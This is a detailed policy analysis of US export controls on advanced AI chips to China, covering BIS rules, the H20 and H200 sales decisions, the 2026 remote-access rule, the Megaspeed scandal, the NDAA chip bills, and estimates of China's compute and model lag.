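In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) again gave China's military modernisation as the reason. The rule also introduced the headquarters test, which required a licence for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, wording that became important three years later.

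Both rules reach far beyond the military, which is the obvious objection to them. A Chinese hospital that wants to analyse scans faces the same restriction as a weapons institute. Supporters reply that the same chip can serve either purpose, and that American officials cannot inspect Chinese data centres to check how it is used. This is reasonable, but it means the controls restrict China's whole AI industry, whatever their stated purpose. BIS has since been more open about this. Its December 2024 rules, which added the fast memory that AI chips need, aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

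### The rule that nobody enforced

By 2024 Singapore, Malaysia and other countries near China were importing far more AI chips than expected for economies of their size. Chinese customers were using some of those chips remotely, through data centres in Southeast Asia, and some were probably being shipped on to China.

The Biden administration responded in its last week in office with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had quotas, and embargoed countries would have stayed cut off. A small buyer could have bought chips totalling up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The rule also covered the trained parameters of some closed AI models.

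The rule's stated aim was to keep advanced AI from hostile users while giving trusted countries access to it. American companies and foreign governments protested, and the allies had a good case. Poland, a NATO member that buys American fighter jets, was not among the 18 countries. A country that could not rely on getting American chips had a reason to look for another supplier.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a simpler one. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes continuing doubt about which parts still applied, because some had only restated older guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip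 License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS had to confirm in June 2026 that chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China still required a licence.

### The H20, banned and then allowed

After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. Its TPP is about 2,400, less than a sixth of an H100's, so it needed no licence. But it reads from memory faster than an H100, which made it attractive for running trained models.

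In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to export the H20 to China, because Chinese buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell. The company could fairly complain that it had followed the published limits and that the government changed them after the chips were made.

The administration changed its mind in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a chip several steps below the best would keep Chinese developers tied to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and which are mostly made in China. In August Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

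Linking H20 sales to magnet supplies was a bigger problem for the policy than the chip's memory, which critics had warned about. If China's access to a chip is dangerous, receiving magnets in return does not reduce the danger. Beijing could also conclude that it might win further concessions on chips by restricting the supply of something else. Few H20s were sold under the deal, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them.

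### The H200 and the 25% share

Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the H20's. The government would take 25% of the revenue. The Constitution bars taxes on exports, so the administration set this up as a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for required testing on the way from Taiwan to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, and it set a separate limit on memory speed, so BIS had learned something from the H20. An exporter has to show several things:

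- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders.
- Shipments to China will not exceed half of what the company has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that banned organisations cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory has tested samples from every shipment.

The 50% cap still allows large exports to China. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 300,000 to China. Those chips would supply nearly 400 times the computing power that a foreign data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The same rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China, so a Chinese firm could have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Beijing than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

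BIS gave little explanation beyond preserving American leadership in AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a fuller argument, which he repeated to House investigators on 1 December 2026. He says that if American companies cannot sell in China, Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, gets a protected home market. Huawei could then use the revenue to improve its products and might end up setting standards for the rest of the world. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, calls this the strongest case against the controls.

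The strength of the argument depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei lacks customers, each Nvidia sale takes one away. If it lacks the equipment to make enough chips, it will sell everything it can produce anyway, and Nvidia's chips add to China's total. How many chips Huawei can make therefore matters more to this dispute than loyalty to Nvidia's software. Chinese demand is also partly a political decision. Beijing wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington allows sales to China, and it can steer companies towards Huawei even when Nvidia's chips are available.

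Few Chinese companies bought the H200, so its sales have not properly tested the argument. The first licences came in May 2026, and Nvidia said they had drawn little interest. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In November, Nvidia said it had stopped selling the chip there.

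Senators from both parties objected that the 25% share gives the government a financial interest in approving sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has also pointed out that Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom months before the H200 decision. The timing gives Congress fair reason to ask questions, but it does not show that Nvidia gave the money in exchange for the decision.

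### Renting chips outside China

Until recently, a Chinese company that cannot buy a B200 chip could rent one from a data centre in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and train its model there. This gave the company nearly all the benefit of owning the chip without bringing it into China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. As an interim final rule, it applies during the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the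 wording as a sign that the administration was split over whether to issue the rule.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS applies this limit to the combined total for all such customers. It also combines the totals for separate sites that operate as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer between two buildings.

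BIS also claims the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered some rentals. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The two tests cover different cases, as hypothetical examples from Japan show.

| Data centre in Japan | Computing power for Chinese companies | New limit | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
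| 10,000 H100s, of which one Chinese company rents 700 | 11.1 million TPP, 7% of the total | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 H100s, of which three Chinese companies rent 300 each | 14.2 million TPP, 9% | Licence | No licence |
| Two linked sites with 5,000 H100s each; one Chinese company rents 400 at each | 12.7 million TPP, 8% | Licence | No licence |
| 500 H100s, of which one Chinese company rents 400 | 6.3 million TPP, 80% | No licence | Licence |

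The rule still applies after the chips are sold. If the operator in the first row rents another 100 H100s to its Chinese customer next year, it will need permission, even if it bought the chips from someone else and never dealt with an American exporter. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may allow some of this business to continue.

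### Knowing the customer's customer

A chip seller cannot see who is using a data centre, so the rule requires it to obtain the operator's checks on its customers, including whether any customer belongs to or takes orders from someone in a D:5 country. If the operator refuses or cannot answer, BIS will presume that the seller knew about a banned use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

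This is probably the most effective part of the rule, because it gives sellers a reason to avoid operators with something to hide, but it will be hard to carry out. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the restriction covers customers from any country who are training a model on a Chinese company's behalf. A Singaporean start-up might not tell the operator about a Chinese client, and the operator's chip supplier would be even less likely to know. Paperwork checks will therefore catch careless companies more easily than those determined to hide their clients.

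The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show someone. A Chinese shopping app can keep using American chips abroad for this, provided that the exporter reports it to BIS and the chips are used for nothing else. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. The chips are the same in both cases, so BIS relies on the report being accurate and the use not changing later.

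The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because export law applies when a chip leaves the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent more computing power from an American data centre than a Japanese data centre could provide without a licence. This is an odd result for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using these chips, although American investigators can at least get to a data centre in the United States.

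The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. It restores older licence requirements for other countries, and Holland & Knight describes separate arrangements for the United Arab Emirates. In the five countries, buyers with American headquarters or parent companies need no licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on each shipment. Microsoft can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. This may improve security, since American companies have more to lose from breaking American law, but Malaysia's government may see it as favouritism.

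Another part of the controls covers Chinese designers who have their chips made at foreign factories. These factories now have fewer ways to show that such a chip is too weak to need a licence. They need a licence for any advanced data-centre chip whose designer BIS has not approved or authorised.

Finally, the rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model parameters. The replacement is stricter in one respect, because its limit is less than half of what the old rule would have let a small buyer acquire each year and covers everything a data centre provides to Chinese customers at one time.

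### Was it already illegal?

BIS told companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS reasoned that the customer receives the results of a calculation, not a chip, a program or a design.

BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over this kind of access, but Congress had not passed it. Opponents can ask why BIS supported a new power if it already had one. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

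BIS has a decent case for applying the new control to future shipments, because the control covers hardware and export law has long let officials restrict a product based on what the buyer will do with it. Barring the use of certain chips to serve certain customers looks much like barring the use of a machine tool to make missile parts. BIS has a weaker case for requiring data centres that already have their chips to get a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition those licences would lift.

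BIS's most doubtful claim is about the past. It now says the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to chips that Chinese companies receive themselves, and it advises anyone who broke the rule to report themselves. This could be consistent with the older advice, because renting out a chip might not be an export, while shipping it to a data centre built for a Chinese tenant might be an export "for" that tenant. But the 2023 text did not mention renting, and a company could hardly have guessed that the threshold was 50%. A court would probably ask why BIS had not said so earlier.

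Companies still have to decide soon whether to report their past rentals. If they do, they may be admitting to something that was legal at the time, but the penalties could be much worse if they stay quiet and BIS turns out to be right. A new law could settle BIS's authority over future rentals, but it would not help companies decide whether to report past ones.

### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal that had made chip exports front-page news. The scandal involved Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips, and the Justice Department is investigating. In early November 2026, reports emerged that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. He resigned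 and returned to the job 11 days later. Beijing denies that she is a spy, and he has testified that he does not believe she is one.

On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports. A year earlier he had said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. In his testimony he denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken export law, and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, although it was still looking into the company and its affiliates.

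Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia's chief lawyer made that decision after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said he learned in 2024 of a federal investigation into Megaspeed. So Nvidia admits that smuggling happens and that it had doubts about this customer, but the claim that Megaspeed moved chips to China remains an allegation.

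The scandal added momentum to bills that were already moving through Congress. A House committee had approved chip tracking by 42 votes to none in March, and by September Senate Republicans had agreed to put export limits in their version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure from the defence bill at the last moment in 2025, but they were much less likely to succeed again with Nvidia's chief executive under oath. On 12 November House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Reuters also reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before the rules tightened.

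The Commerce Department is also under pressure. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Three bills in one defence law

Shortly before Huang's hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip bills to the 2027 NDAA, the annual defence law. House and Senate leaders had already approved the plan, and Scott's was the last signature needed, according to people who spoke to the journalist Maggie Eastland. BIS can now rewrite its policy in a day, but the bills would write parts of it into law, which only Congress can change.

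The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Trump has said he does not want China to have those chips, so in the short term the ban would mostly prevent him from changing his mind. The ban, as Eastland describes it, would not cover the H200, which is a generation older. But the bill would also let Congress review advanced chip sales much as it reviews arms sales, and block licences for countries such as China. If the procedure works as it does for arms, the president could veto an attempt to block a sale, and Congress would need two thirds of both chambers to override him, which it has never achieved for an arms sale. The rest of the bill deals with Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and could give the November rule the firmer legal basis it needs.

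Technology companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, have lobbied hard against these bills, arguing that they would stifle innovation and help foreign competitors. The complaint has some force against a fixed ban, because a chip that is too powerful to sell now may be ordinary in 18 months, and Congress is slower than BIS to change an outdated rule.

### Tracking a chip

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad, or monitoring of inventories. Exporters would also have to report chips that had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call.

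One way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message, and the chip answers with a signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within that time cannot be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network could also cause the delay.

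Location tracking would help against smuggling, but a smuggler can disconnect the chips from the internet. BIS would then know that something was wrong, but not where the chips had gone. Tracking also does not show who is renting a chip. A company in Shenzhen could rent chips that never leave Malaysia, so tracking does not replace the customer checks in the November rule.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, three days before Huang testified in public, Nvidia said it would require many of its cloud-computing customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking cannot work at all. It may still not work against someone who controls the machine and wants to cheat, because software that a data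 centre's owner runs is easier to fool than a check built into the chip.

The industry also objects that tracking would strengthen a belief among foreigners that American products can't be trusted. This objection, which a trade association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google made in a September letter to congressional leaders, is harder to dismiss. A foreign government might well hesitate to run its hospitals on chips that send data to the US government. The risk would be smaller if the chips sent only their rough location, which is enough to show whether they are in Malaysia or China.

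### The machines that make chips

China can also respond to the controls by making more of its own chips. To limit this, the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, especially ASML's lithography machines. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments. If those talks failed, the United States would impose its own controls on the allies' companies.

The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. The company expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the bill would let Washington decide what a Dutch company may sell. American trade groups warned that the bill would hurt relations with the countries whose cooperation it depends on. The threat gives the talks some urgency, and controls on tools fail if one major supplier stays out, but allies who feel bullied can enforce the controls poorly.

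Negotiators weakened the bill by letting companies such as ASML ask for US permission to send engineers to service restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. An earlier version would have banned this servicing. The change could be a large concession because the machines need constant maintenance. A service ban would have reduced the output of existing factories, while a sales ban only stops new ones from opening. The effect would depend on how often BIS grants permission, and a future administration could offer it in exchange for something else.

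### Has the defence law passed?

The FY 2027 defense policy bill had not passed by 4 December 2026, and its final text was not public. The House passed its version in July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate failed to open debate on its version that month, and leaders of the two chambers then negotiated a joint text. Eastland's sources expected the joint text to appear within days. Both chambers would have to approve it and Trump would have to sign it.

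Passage looked likely, because Congress has passed a defence law every year for more than half a century. The details were less certain, because the White House usually makes its last requests at this stage and the descriptions of the three bills came from people who had seen them in private talks. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 to fall just below earlier limits, and a small change to a definition could decide whether the ban covers a similar chip designed next year.

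## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably left China with far less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, and made what it has more expensive. The evidence that they have slowed the progress of Chinese AI models is weaker. Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones in 2026, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

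Congress and BIS could reasonably want the policy to slow progress in Chinese models, reduce China's total stock of chips, raise costs, and weaken China's military use of AI. Achieving one of these goals does not always achieve the others. For example, China could lose half its chips without delaying its best model if developers moved chips from less important work to training. The effect on the military is the hardest to judge. The military needs far fewer chips than a big AI company and would probably get them first, and none of the estimates below measures what it has.

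### How far behind are the models?

The most detailed American measurement comes from the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. In April 2026 it examined V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The method comes from school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together:

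chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimated models' abilities from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It found that the American model closest to V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's method puts ability and task difficulty on the same scale, and a model solves a task half the time when the two are equal.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tasks chosen. On one set of maths competition problems, V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 appeared only about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

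CAISI belongs to the same department as the office that writes the export controls, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. The article's more useful objection is that CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away, while an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows a fairly steady gap. A widening gap would be better evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI.

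Epoch AI finds an average lag of only four months since January 2026, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the figure is only a rough guide to China's position because the open-weight group can include American models and leaves out closed Chinese ones. The figure may also be too low, because public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. Doubling Epoch's figure gives eight months, the same as CAISI's, though the match could be a coincidence.

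Chinese models have been catching up at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), four to seven months behind closed models. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

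The estimate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is less certain because CAISI based it on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 attempted attacks with its safeguards in place. The practical gap may be smaller than CAISI measured for a criminal, who can't switch off a closed model's safeguards as easily as the testers could.

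Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These numbers are hard to interpret because the gap varies by test. V4 was 3 percentage points behind on the maths problems and 34 behind on PortBench, so an average can change a lot when someone adds or drops an easy test.

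Measuring the lag in months has a different weakness, because it only describes the past. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June, matching a closed model that was 3.4 months old. By then the best closed model had reached 60, and Zhipu might need much more or much less than 3.4 months to gain the other nine points.

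### How much compute does China have?

The gap in compute is much larger. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the compute that Chinese companies get from their main sources.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
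| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Press reports, court cases and a simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Shipment figures and estimates |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data-centre projects and a simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

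A colleague separately estimated the total, starting instead from the compute needed to train and run Chinese models, and got nearly the same number. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

Published estimates of China's share of world AI compute run from 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk's total is higher, at about 14% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, because it includes rented chips. Its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips (about 6%) and for all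 chips inside China (9%) are close to Epoch AI's two estimates.

The same data show how the controls raised costs. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's weakened H20s, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the purchases at almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 for each H100-equivalent. In the same analysis, one batch of actual H100s works out at $25,000 each, so H20 buyers paid more than three times as much for the same processing power. The penalty was smaller for companies that mainly wanted to run finished models, because the H20 has fast memory. Epoch says smugglers' prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's.

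### Can Huawei fill the gap?

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make about 5.9 million much more powerful ones. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges, that figure reaches only 6%.

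Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for this by connecting more chips, and plans systems of up to 8,192, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's current racks. But chips at opposite ends of such a large system have to share busy connections, and Huawei has not published the figures outsiders need to judge how well the system works.

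Its tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Epoch arrived at its production estimate by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled, or smuggled in during 2025.
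- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

That forecast is probably too low for Huawei's output, because it leaves out smuggling and the slower memory that half of this year's chips use. It also counts only the chips' capacity for arithmetic. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. But Epoch calculates that even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

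### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents named in indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false accusations and undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers by how much each probably sells.

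The first calculation depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch assumes they detect about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before other adjustments, an alleged total of 300,000 would imply a true total of 375,000 if they detected 80%, and 3 million if they detected 10%. Two cases account for about nine tenths of the alleged total. In one, prosecutors say employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips. The other is Megaspeed, where Epoch's model allows for the possibility that no chips reached China.

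ChinaTalk's smuggling figure is similar, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates draw on an earlier one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by this much for a product with such an active black market.

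Rented capacity is even harder to count. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing power goes to Chinese customers, and none gave a figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has.

Distance probably doesn't stop Chinese developers from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the delay in sending data so far, but the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during training can stay inside one building in Malaysia while the engineers sit in Beijing. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

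### Why the models are closer than the compute

Model quality does not fall in proportion to compute. If the compute behind the best models quadruples every year, a developer with a quarter of the leader's compute would be about a year behind, and less if it had better algorithms or could learn from the leader's published work.

National totals also include many chips that aren't used to train the best models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that the leading developers use only a minority of the world's supply. A Chinese company can therefore compete with OpenAI on a single training run even though China has far fewer chips than the United States. The shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments the company can run at once and how many customers it can serve. Epoch expects the leading developers to use a much larger share of the world's compute within a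 few years, and America's advantage in chips could then have more effect on the models themselves.

Chinese companies already appear weaker at making money from their models. According to Epoch, the six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips could be part of the reason, but they also charge less and give many of their models away.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

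Those low revenues also complicate the argument for the controls. Chinese developers have less money than their American rivals, so they would probably own fewer chips even if Nvidia could sell them any chip it makes. The controls may account for most of the gap in compute, but they cannot account for all of it.

Stockpiles delay the effect of the chip controls. Huawei was still building chips in 2026 with memory that the United States restricted in 2024, so anyone who judged that rule after a year would have seen little effect. Smuggling and renting chips weaken the effect and also hide it, because a model trained on restricted chips looks like evidence that its developer didn't need them. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, lets a developer benefit from American compute without having access to it.

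Better algorithms are the hardest factor to account for, because the controls may have encouraged them. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it found that they cost more and performed worse than American ones. By April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Scarce chips give engineers a good reason to save compute, but they might have done so anyway to win customers.

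Beijing has also kept chips out. IFP reported that in 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives. Some of the fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales is therefore due to Beijing's bans rather than US export controls.

Chinese companies describe the chip shortage differently, depending partly on what they sell. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company but the ban on advanced chips was. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions, because clusters of Huawei chips could match the best foreign products. TechCentral contrasted his confidence with the billions that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had spent hoarding Nvidia chips. The hoarding is better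 evidence than either founder's statement, because Liang would gain from looser controls and Ren would gain if customers trusted Huawei's chips.

### The case that the controls work

Most Chinese developers still want American chips, despite having had several years, plenty of talent and strong government encouragement to stop using them. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still ran most of its services on Western hardware. These reports are direct evidence that a leading developer was delayed, which benchmark comparisons cannot provide.

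Early signs suggest that the limits on renting are also having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asian data centres, which would be expected if operators were turning Chinese customers away. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but it attributes this partly to tighter defences against distillation.

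The estimates of Huawei's production also weaken Nvidia's argument that its sales in China hold Huawei back. Huawei is currently short of memory rather than customers, so Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's compute. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei's weakness is a reason to keep the controls.

### The case that they speed up self-sufficiency

The opposing argument is about the longer term. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a report by the industry analyst firm Futurum. Futurum expects China to become self-sufficient in AI processors in 2027 or 2028. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast that Huawei will stay three or four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, because China could supply itself with chips that are worse than Nvidia's.

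The controls could help Huawei most in software. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because the world's best AI developers have spent years finding faults in them. Epoch, which is sceptical that Huawei will catch up this decade, accepts that export controls could start the same process in China by pushing developers onto Huawei chips. DeepSeek is already converting its code to run on Huawei's chips. Once a company has done that work, it has less reason to go back to Nvidia, even if Washington relaxes the controls.

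The export controls increase demand for Huawei's chips, but so do Beijing's own bans on Nvidia chips. The controls also restrict Huawei's supply of memory and chipmaking machines. On current evidence, the lost supply matters more than the added demand, and it probably will for another year or two. After that, Epoch expects Chinese memory production to catch up somewhat, with Nvidia's usable supply falling from 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. The case for the controls would then depend more on the machines that make processors, and on whether the Dutch and other allies keep restricting them.

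### What would tell the two apart

Huawei's production in 2027 should be the clearest test, because the foreign memory will have run out by then. If output falls or stalls, the controls are limiting Huawei as their supporters say. If it keeps growing quickly, analysts can take the new chips apart to see who made the memory. Chinese HBM would support the argument about self-sufficiency, while Korean HBM would suggest smuggling.

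The chips that Chinese developers choose for their best models will also be informative. Using Huawei chips to answer customers' questions is relatively easy, but training on them can be much harder, as DeepSeek found with R2. If several companies trained leading models on Huawei chips while they could still get Nvidia's, that would mean the software gap had mostly closed.

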